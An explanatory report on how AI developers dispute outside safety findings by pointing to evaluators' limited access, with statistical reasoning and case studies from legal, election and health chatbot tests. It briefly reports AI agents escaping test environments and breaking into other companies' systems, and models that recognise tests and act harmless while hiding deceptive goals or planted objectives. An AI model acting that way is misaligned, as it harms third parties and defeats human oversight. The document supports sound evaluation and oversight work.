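# How AI developers dispute outside safety findings by pointing to limited access

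## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what they are allowed to see

AI developers test their systems before and after release. External evaluators, who are people or organizations outside the developer, also test these systems or examine the developer's safety claims. Most of the leading systems run only on servers that the developer controls, so the developer decides how much an evaluator sees. It can then dispute an unwelcome finding by pointing to what the evaluator did not see. This is the limited-access objection, the argument that a finding deserves less weight because the evaluator lacked the right system, data, settings or context.

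*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI tools for legal research and reported that each gave false or wrongly sourced answers to more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool it tested was Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a library of how-to guides and checklists. In May 2024, Thomson Reuters objected that the right tool for legal research was AI-Assisted Research, part of its legal database Westlaw. One of the researchers told the legal technology site LawNext that they had asked for that tool three times without getting it (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). Thomson Reuters gave it to them only after the study came out, according to the statement in infoDOCKET's *New Findings* (2024).

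The complaint had some merit, since Practical Law is a narrower product, but only Thomson Reuters could have provided the missing access. Readers have to decide how far to discount the finding. The same question arises with systems where much more is at stake, and where testers may lack access to a safety filter, a usage log or the model itself. Anyone judging such a dispute has to work out whether the missing access could have changed the result, and test designers would rather settle that before the company replies.

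### The evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum's report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three jobs for outside assessors: checking how the developer ran its own tests, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. This is the industry's own account, since large AI developers fund and run the Forum.

Some outside testers work under contract to the developer. A company might hire biosecurity specialists, for example, to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon. These testers work closely with the developer's staff, so they may see a lot, but confidentiality terms may let them disclose little of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on audits that were called "external" even though the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of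 a bad result.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research bring their own test suites. METR is known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Developers often let them query a model shortly before release, sometimes with access to its raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. In the autumn of 2026 some developers offered more. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI said in November that staff from four organisations would work inside the company. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said OpenAI's arrangement fell far short of its promise.

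Governments have evaluators too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The British and American institutes have had unusually deep access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. Membership in the network does not guarantee such access. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan,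 Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran any model.

University researchers usually test models through an ordinary account or an API, an interface that lets software query a model directly. Some developers give them free credits to do this. Researchers can study openly published models as deeply as they like. Studying closed models is riskier, because a developer that dislikes the research can close the researchers' account or threaten to sue.

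Journalists and campaign groups generally start with the public product, under the same terms of service as any customer. This lets them test what people actually use, but Charnock and colleagues describe drawbacks for anyone who gets access only after release. The public version's safeguards can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and rate limits can keep a sample too small for firm statistics.

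### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The usual terms for evaluators' access come from software testing, by way of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. The evaluator can learn whether a chatbot will explain how to make a certain poison when asked in a certain way, but if it refuses, they can't tell why. The refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter in front of the model, and the two look the same from outside.

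White-box access lets an evaluator inspect a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values the model computes as it handles an input), and fine-tune the model, which means training it further. To find out whether trained refusals are hiding a dangerous skill, an evaluator can remove the refusals by fine-tuning and then test the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team with only an API did not. White-box access does not, however, show what the developer's own staff found in their tests or what they decided to do about it.

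Outside-the-box access gives an evaluator the material around the model: training data, code, documentation and internal test results. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a DNA-matching program called FST, whose source code was released under a court order. Reviewers found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA, which its documentation did not reveal. Others later showed that this choice could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Without a working model to query, however, an evaluator who has these files cannot find out how the system responds to an attack that nobody has yet tried.

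Grey-box access covers the range between black-box and white-box access. For example, an evaluator might see the probability that a model gave to each possible next word, but not the model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights.

### A scale for access

These categories cover the model and the papers about it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues added time, treating model access, information about the model and the length of the test as separate things that a developer can grant or withhold. They did this because companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a guide to meeting the duties in the EU's AI Act, commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, and the Code largely leaves that word undefined. They proposed an Access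 Level for each of the three standards the Code names as possibly appropriate.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, raw chain of thought, checkpoints (versions saved during training), a version without refusal training, safety filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
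| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | AL1, plus tool and run-time settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | AL2, plus activations and other internals, unrestricted fine-tuning, the safety filters themselves | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

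The matching in the last column is the authors' interpretation, and they say the Code allows others. The table is still a useful yardstick, because even its lowest level, AL1, gives evaluators more access than the label "black-box" suggests and more than they had in some well-known tests. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most, so those tests fell short of AL1 on time alone. The authors knew of no external evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed commercial model, but they thought AL2 was "clearly within reach".

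Charnock and colleagues doubt that an evaluator can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another, because some flaws, such as a backdoor that only a secret trigger sets off, are very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. Goyal and colleagues found that such substitution is sometimes possible. They trained automated auditors with different amounts of access, queries and computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups. Access to the internals was decisive when the task was to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a commercial chatbot, though which resource helps more probably still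 depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out.

### What else a developer can limit

Evaluators who are formally granted broad access can still face restrictions on their testing. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

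Terms of service can limit how many queries outside testers run. LexisNexis, the other company in the Stanford legal study, forbids automated queries, which is one reason the study used only 202 questions.

Developers update their systems constantly, so the model an evaluator tests may differ from the one that is released. An evaluator who gets a checkpoint early has more time to test it, but the developer is also more likely to say later that it was not the model the public received.

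Testing a model with its safeguards on measures what a user can get out of the product today, while testing with them off measures what the model could do if someone found a way past them. Many evaluators need both kinds of test, but a developer may allow only one. Testing through an API complicates this, because an API often lacks the safeguards of the consumer product.

Contact with the developer's staff matters because an odd result can be a real finding or an error caused by a wrong setting, and sometimes only an engineer at the company can tell which. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access to systems, information and staff before a review begins, so that the developer cannot easily restrict it once there are unwelcome findings.

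Finally, evaluators need permission to publish, because a finding they cannot publish is of little use to anyone outside the company. AEF-1, the checklist of minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025, covers technical access, computing power and time. Its conditions also include evaluators' control over the scope, the methods and, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, the presentation of results.

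### Who knows, and who chooses

The developer knows more than the evaluator, and the evaluator usually knows more than the reader, a situation economists call asymmetric information. Cen and colleagues, who studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems, list seven things that one side tends to have and the other to lack: models, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The last three get less attention. In the legal-research dispute, only the vendors knew what lawyers really typed into the tools, so if a vendor called the test questions unrepresentative, no outsider could check. Anthropic cites narrowing this gap as a reason for giving evaluators access, though the public still depends on what those evaluators are allowed to pass on.

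Selective access means that the developer chooses who sees what. There can be good reasons to choose carefully, and the Frontier Model Forum advises giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". But selective access also lets developers pick their own examiners, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a motive to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be. Readers may not learn who the evaluators were. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without naming the third parties.

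Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which a claimant must show why access is necessary, but can't do so without material the other side holds. External evaluators without a court's backing face much the same problem when they ask a company for access, and again when the company tells them they had too little.

In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. A developer that shares Google's view has little basis for objecting that an evaluator saw only inputs and outputs.

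When developers do complain, the limited-access objection takes one of four forms:

- Wrong system: the evaluator tested a product, version or configuration other than the one that people use.
- Missing data: the evaluator lacked figures that only the company holds, such as usage logs, and so misjudged how often something happens.
- Missing context: the evaluator saw a real behaviour but did not know about the other safeguards, internal tests or intended uses that change its significance.
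- Unauthorised access: the evaluator got the evidence by breaking the developer's rules, which in the developer's view taints the finding and may justify closing the account or going to court.

A company can raise more than one objection at once. LexisNexis, whose tool performed best in the Stanford study, told LawNext that the tests predated an upgrade and that its own analysis showed a much lower error rate.

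## When limited access weakens a finding, and when it does not

An external evaluator might report that a particular failure can happen, that it happens at a given rate, or that the evaluator found no failures in testing. Each claim requires different access, so a gap in access that invalidates one may not affect another.

### Three kinds of claim

To show that a failure can happen, an evaluator needs only one example that other people can reproduce in the real product. Black-box access is enough for this, and in one respect it is more useful than access to the training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the learning method. An auditor who has only the data therefore can't tell how the finished model will behave, whereas black-box testing shows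 the outputs of the system in dispute. Cen and Alur compare this kind of testing to crash-testing a car, and a carmaker could hardly dismiss a failed crash test because the testers hadn't seen the blueprints.

Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same question may get nine safe answers and then a dangerous one. Evaluators should report how many attempts they made, but one dangerous answer in ten is still a failure. The developer can fairly reply that the evaluators used the wrong product, changed a setting, or mistook useless instructions for dangerous ones. Lack of access to usage logs does not weaken the finding, because the logs might show that few people ever ask the question, but not that the recorded answer never happened.

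Reproducing a failure does not show why the system fails or whether the developer was careless. Cen and Alur cite Facebook's News Feed, where around 2017 one of the ranking formulas gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. Outsiders could have noticed angry posts near the top of their feeds, but they needed internal documents to learn about the formula and what the company knew.

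To make a claim about a rate, an evaluator must be able to say what larger set of queries the test questions represent. The Stanford researchers' figure of more than 17% describes the 202 questions in their legal study, and the error rate in law offices could differ because it depends on what lawyers ask.

A chatbot's overall failure rate can depend heavily on what its users ask. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 20% of questions about mixing medicines and to 0.1% of all other questions. If 1% of its users' questions are about mixing medicines, its overall failure rate is about 0.3%. If 10% are, the rate is about 2.1%, seven times as high. An evaluator without usage logs can't tell which overall rate is right but can still measure the 20%, and a careful evaluator would report only that. A developer that finds the figure misleading can publish how often users ask about mixing medicines.

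Auditors measuring a rate often gain little from access to a model's internals. Cen and Alur discuss New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, so the auditor mainly needs demographic information about the applicants. Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor with this information needs more than black-box access. The city's rules also forbid auditors to infer an applicant's missing race or gender. An employer that never recorded them could therefore have thousands of applications but too few usable ones for a reliable result. Access to the model's weights would not supply the missing data.

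A finding of no failure depends most on access, because it is only as reliable as the test's ability to detect failures. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) notes that outside black-box assessments have identified risks but struggle with some more complex model tendencies. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in a test and act differently once released.

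A test can miss just as much because of when it is run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is working to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, since nobody can detect what an earlier version did by questioning a later one.

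Evaluators can support a clean result by running the same test on a model with a known flaw. In the planted-objective experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, the team with only API access missed the hidden objective. If a team with similar access found no hidden objective in a commercial model, that would be weak evidence that there was none.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of these differences. In an example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw, so the chance that a given system is flawed is 30% before any test. A full-access test finds 80% of the flawed systems, and a limited-access test finds 30%. Each test also wrongly flags 5% of the sound systems.

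The full-access test flags 240 of the 300 flawed systems and 35 of the 700 sound ones. Of the 275 systems it flags, 240 have the flaw, or 87%. The limited test flags only 90 of the flawed systems, along with the same 35 sound ones, so 90 of its 125 positive results are right, or 72%. In general:

chance of a flaw after a positive result = (prior chance × detection rate) ÷ (prior chance × detection rate + chance of no flaw × false-alarm rate)

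The same reasoning applies to a clean result, using the number of flawed systems the test missed and the number of sound systems it passed. The full-access test passes 725 systems, 60 of them flawed. The limited test passes 875 systems, 210 of them flawed. The table adds two versions of the limited test with different false-alarm rates.

| Test | Flaws found | False alarms | Chance of a flaw after a positive result | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
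|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 80% | 5% | 87% | 8% |
| Limited access | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |
| Limited access, more false alarms | 30% | 10% | 56% | 25% |
| Limited access, positive results rechecked | 30% | 1% | 93% | 23% |

A positive result from the limited test still raises the probability of a flaw from 30% to 72%. A clean result lowers it only to 24%, whereas a clean result from the full-access test would lower it to 8%. Limited access therefore weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. A developer that advertises a clean result from a week of black-box testing but dismisses a failure found with the same access is treating the weaker evidence as the stronger.

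To weaken a positive finding substantially, a developer has to show how the evaluator's limited access would cause false alarms, not just that access was limited. Limited access mostly makes a test miss flaws, and a test that misses most flaws can still be right about the ones it reports. If the developer shows that the false-alarm rate was 10% instead of 5%, the chance of a flaw falls to 56%. If the test raised false alarms on 30% of sound systems, the same rate at which it detects real flaws, a positive result would carry no information.

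An evaluator who reruns every apparent failure, checks the settings and asks an expert whether the answer is really dangerous may cut false alarms to 1%, as in the last row of the table. A positive result from the limited test is then more reliable than one from the full-access test. The evaluator still finds only 90 of the 300 flawed systems, so these checks do little to make clean results more reliable.

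The problems developers usually cite differ greatly in how they affect the false-alarm rate. Testing the wrong system can raise it sharply, for instance when an evaluator tests an API that lacks the consumer product's filters and reports the result as a failure of that product. Missing context can also raise it if another safeguard would have stopped the harm. Missing usage data affects estimates of how often a failure occurs, but not whether a recorded failure is real. Breaking the terms of service does not make an output less genuine, although the evaluator may be unable to reproduce it if the developer closes the account.

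Evaluation awareness can occasionally help the developer's case too. A model that treats an artificial scenario as fiction might do things it would not do if it thought the scenario was real. This is a reasonable objection because it explains how the test could raise a false alarm, and the evaluator can check it by repeating the test in a more realistic setting.

A developer may also say that its own tests make a flaw unlikely. If the chance of a flaw before the outside test is 5% instead of 30%, a positive result from the limited test, with 5% false alarms, raises it only to 24%. Even the full-access test would raise it only to 46%, so the developer's argument then depends on its internal evidence, not the evaluator's limited access. Readers have no reason to accept the 5% figure until they can judge that evidence.

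Some false alarms have nothing to do with access. Cen and Alur warn that auditors who test for many problems or test repeatedly lose the usual statistical guarantees unless they correct for the number of tests. An evaluator who runs 20 independent tests on a sound system, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer can reasonably ask how many tests found no problem before the one that was publicized.

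### What a run of clean results can rule out

Surgeons face a similar problem when they report an operation with no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged them to remember the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, where *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. They took the rule from the Canadian statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper has the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

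The rule follows from a short calculation. If a system fails at rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. With 300 trials the limit is 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. At that rate, a product that answers a million questions a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

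If a legal study of 202 questions had found no errors, the true error rate could still have been as high as 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 queries, an evaluator would need 30,000 trials without a failure. Rate limits and bans on automated queries can prevent evaluators from running that many, which directly weakens the reassurance anyone can draw from the test.

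The 1% limit holds only if the trials are independent, they resemble the use that the claim is about, and the evaluator recognises every failure. For example, 300 rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single trial. If the person or program marking the answers catches only half of the failures, the limit for 300 trials doubles to 2%.

Evaluators can find a larger share of the real problems with a fixed number of queries by choosing each query based on earlier answers, as Cen and Alur recommend. But because the evaluator is then looking for failures, the share of queries that fail cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter one.

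Cen and Alur found a related problem in the New York hiring rules, which ask for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant". Significance tests can reject a starting assumption but can't confirm it. If the test starts by assuming the tool is fair, and the tool is fair, it makes no sense to keep collecting data until the result is significant. The auditor can instead state the largest bias consistent with the data, much as one can use the rule of three to state the largest failure rate.

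### When the developer withholds the evidence

Sometimes the developer has a record that could settle the matter, such as a usage log or an internal test report, but does not release it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why readers might then assume the worst, in what is called the unravelling argument.

In a simple example, five developers have systems that fail at rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each knows its own rate, but readers know only the range. If all five stay silent, readers assume each has the average rate, 3%, so the developers at 1% and 2% gain by publishing. Once they do, readers know that the other three average 4%, so the developer at 3% publishes too. The last two average 4.5%, which gives the developer at 4% a reason to publish. Only the developer at 5% stays silent, and readers can infer its rate from that.

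The argument needs strong assumptions: readers know that the developer has the information, the developer can release it credibly and at no cost, and both sides read it the same way. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers keep back even information whose disclosure would not affect future earnings, such as earnings forecasts. He explained this by the possibility that a manager has no information to disclose. Investors who can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or doesn't know can't treat silence as an admission.

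In the example of the five developers, suppose each has only a 50% chance of having measured its failure rate. Those that measured 1%, 2% or 3% publish. Those that measured 4% or 5% stay silent, and readers can't distinguish them from developers that never measured. Readers' best estimate for a silent developer is about 3.4%, so a developer with a 5% failure rate looks safer if it says nothing. It also has a reason to keep readers unsure whether it ever checked.

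AI companies often hold evidence about their models that outsiders cannot get. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with reporting that their research models had broken out of test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He adds that people outside the companies had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

Anyone judging a dispute should therefore find out whether the evidence exists. Sometimes the company has already indicated that it does. LexisNexis cited its own analysis against the Stanford study, so the analysis evidently existed, and readers who couldn't see its methods could fairly give it little weight. In other cases the evaluator can ask the developer whether it has the record. Answering yes or no reveals little, and a developer that answers yes can no longer use the excuse that Dye identified.

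A developer with a good system may also have reasons to withhold evidence about it. A usage log may contain private conversations, and a report on a safety filter may help people get around it. What readers should infer when a developer withholds such evidence depends on how likely a developer with nothing to hide would be to publish it.

The earlier example can include the developer's silence, again with invented numbers. After a positive result from the limited test, the chance of a flaw is 72%, and readers know that the developer has an internal report that would settle the question. Suppose developers of sound systems would publish such a report 80% of the time and developers of flawed systems 20% of the time. If the developer stays silent, the chance of a flaw rises to 91%. If secrecy is common, and the rates are only 30% for sound systems and 10% for flawed ones, silence raises the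 chance only to 77%. A developer that could safely show the report to a trusted outsider but refuses is closer to the first case.

People tend to infer too little from what others withhold. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information. How much the informed players withheld was closely related to how they expected the other players to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average.

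A laboratory game differs greatly from a dispute over an AI system, where the readers may be journalists or regulators with some practice in reading company statements. But the feedback that might have helped the players is scarce in such disputes, because the public seldom learns what an unpublished report contained. A column on these experiments at VoxEU, an economics policy site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

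Rules can also decide who loses when evidence is missing. Cen and Alur point out that if New York's hiring law presumes a tool is fair until an auditor proves otherwise, employers do best by releasing as little historical data as they can. If the law presumed the opposite, employers would want to release enough data to clear themselves. Public arguments about AI safety rarely have a formal presumption, but readers supply one. If they treat a system as safe until someone with full access proves otherwise, they give the developer a reason to refuse full access.

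### Why more access may not help

The evaluator with the most access is not necessarily the one to believe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and asks how to ensure that evaluators' new access to AI companies' operations produces useful results. The invented example assumed that full access raised the detection rate from 30% to 80%, but an evaluator with full access and a poor test might still find only 30% of the flaws. A clean result would then be no more reassuring than one obtained with limited access, though it might sound more authoritative.

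In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) argue that benchmarks and safety tests are subject to the same competitive pressures as the products they measure. As companies and their models learn what evaluators look for, test results improve and may drift away from behaviour in real use. More queries of the same kind would only measure behaviour in tests more precisely. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports similar doubts about the state of the science, and about evaluators' independence, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outsiders.

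In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as scientific experiments and asks what each one measured and what claims that supports. In her example from biology, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, based on finding less of it in treated cells. But the cells might be breaking the protein down faster, and even a bigger laboratory would need to run a different experiment to find out. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make the same kind of criticism of GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

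These criticisms apply to developers' internal tests as much as to outsiders' work, so a developer can't rebut a finding just by pointing out that its own staff had more access. It has to say what they tested and found. The criticisms don't justify keeping access narrow, because some claims can't be tested without more of it.

### Questions for judging an objection

1. What does the finding claim? One reproducible failure does not need usage logs, but a rate needs a known sample, and a clean result needs a test that could have found the problem.
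2. What exactly did the evaluator lack? "They didn't have full access" is too vague to assess. "They tested Practical Law, and lawyers do research in Westlaw" is specific enough to check.
3. Could the missing access have changed the result, and in which direction? If it would only have exposed further failures, the finding stands and may understate the problem. If it would have exposed a false alarm, the developer should be able to explain how.
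4. Can someone repeat the test with the gap filled? If only the developer can make that possible, whether it agrees to do so is part of the evidence.
5. Does the developer have a record that would settle the matter, and could it release the record safely in some form? Silence counts for more when the answer to both is yes.
6. Does the developer hold favourable findings to the same standard? A company that considers a week of black-box testing too little to establish a failure should not cite a week of black-box testing as evidence of safety.

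## Showing that the right system was tested

When a developer says an evaluator tested the wrong system, running the same test on the right one is a way to check the complaint. Thomson Reuters objected that the Stanford researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and eventually let them test the Westlaw tool.

### The legal-research study, before and after

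Companies that sell AI to lawyers had said their tools avoided hallucinations, or false statements. The tools search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. One Thomson Reuters executive said this cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". To test such claims, Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, so nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 asked about law that had changed or differs between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption.

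The researchers pasted each question by hand into a new conversation and graded the answers themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source. A fourth person, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and gave the same grade on 85% of them.

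In Stanford's test, Ask Practical Law AI gave accurate answers only about a fifth of the time. Emily Colbert, who manages the product, made the fair point in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* that the company had designed it to decline questions its own guides didn't cover, which included many of Stanford's. LawNext pointed out that the researchers had also held the executive's "nearly zero" claim against Practical Law, although he had been talking about Westlaw. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at a law firm, tried one of the questions the study highlighted on the Westlaw tool. The question wrongly assumes that Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. Westlaw's tool corrected the mistake, which Practical Law's had accepted.

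The two sides disagree about when the researchers got access. Colbert says Thomson Reuters provided it in the days before publication, when the researchers offered an advance read. Magesh and colleagues say it came after they first released their results. Thomson Reuters said in a statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that it had "now made this product available" and that researchers should do such studies in partnership with the industry. The researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May.

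LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the new results were worse for the company. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
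| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Practical Law, so the first test had understated what Thomson Reuters could offer. But it also gave about twice as many hallucinated ones. When the two tools gave a complete answer, they hallucinated at almost the same rate, so Practical Law had looked safer mainly because it declined to answer so often. The researchers suggest that Westlaw's longer answers, at 350 words on average against 219 for Lexis+ AI, created more chances for error. In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law.

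The objection was therefore sound, but the tool the researchers had initially lacked access to had a higher hallucination rate than the one they first tested. A blogger who had criticised the first version for using the wrong tool called the update "rigorous and insightful" in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*. The peer-reviewed article that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025 has the same headline figures.

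Thomson Reuters then shifted its objection from the product Stanford had tested to the questions the researchers had asked. Mike Dahn, the company's head of Westlaw product management, wrote that its own tests had found the tool about 90% accurate on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. He thought Stanford's figure might be lower because the researchers had asked types of question the company "very rarely or never" saw.

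Suppose this explanation is right, both sides graded answers the same way, and the tool was perfect on every question unlike Stanford's. Questions like Stanford's could then make up at most 17% of what customers ask, or overall accuracy would fall below 90%. That seems low, because two-fifths of Stanford's questions were general legal research, where hallucinations were also common. The two sides may have graded differently, though, and Dahn published neither the company's questions nor its grading rules. Magesh and colleagues accept that they chose hard questions. They wanted to know whether the vendors had solved hallucination, and a 33% hallucination rate on reasonable questions is enough to show that Thomson Reuters had not.

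LexisNexis was also right that the researchers had tested an old version. They finished testing Lexis+ AI on 22 April, and the company released its upgrade late that month. Magesh and colleagues say their results do not cover the newer version. But a company that updates its product every few weeks can make this objection to almost any published test. LexisNexis told LawNext that the upgrade addressed many of the problems in the study and that it "would expect even better performance", but it gave no test results for the new version.

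### Tests through an API

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, run by the newsroom Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and other experts to test five AI models. Their software sent 26 questions to all five models through APIs (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*). Teams of experts rated the 130 answers and, by majority, judged 51% of them inaccurate. When asked how to register to vote in Nevada, four of the five models wrongly answered that registration closes weeks before the election, though the state has allowed registration on election day since 2019.

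Meta's Llama 2 was among the three worst performers, with more than 60% of its answers rated inaccurate. A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told Proof News that using APIs made the analysis "meaningless", because Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public would use a product called Meta AI. He said that Meta had asked Meta AI the same questions and that most of the responses directed users to state election authorities. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic had announced a pop-up that sent people with election questions to a voting information site, but it did not appear for people using Claude through the API.

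Meta's objection was sound about Meta AI, because the test could not show how often that product misled voters. Angwin and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots might perform better or worse than the APIs. One participating official said that "the chatbots are not ready for prime time", but the evidence did not support a claim that broad.

"Meaningless" was also an overstatement, because developers were building products on Llama 2, and Proof News found it in web-based chatbots including Perplexity Labs and Poe. Someone who asked one of those services about voting would not have had Meta AI's protections. Roberts referred developers to Meta's Responsible Use Guide but, according to Fortune (2024), was not sure whether it specifically covered elections. Proof News found that it did not. The guide did tell developers they were responsible for assessing the risks of their own applications. Meta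 was therefore answering criticism of the model by pointing to its own product, while leaving other companies to build their own protections.

Meta's evidence was also thin. "The majority of responses" could mean anywhere from 14 to 25 of the 26, and Roberts did not say whether the remaining answers were correct. If either side had published both sets of answers, readers could have seen how much of the problem Meta AI removed.

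Meta could have pointed out that the testers reached Llama 2 through Deep Infra, a company that hosts other developers' models, and that output limits cut off some of the longer answers. The cutoffs might explain some of the answers that raters marked as incomplete, but they can hardly explain Llama 2's answer that Californians can vote by text message.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, faced similar questions when it tested OpenAI's models. Its *Fake Friend* (2025) found that more than half of ChatGPT's responses to 1,200 prompts were harmful. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, the group used the API to send 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. The prompts covered self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Landymore reported in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually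 Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52.

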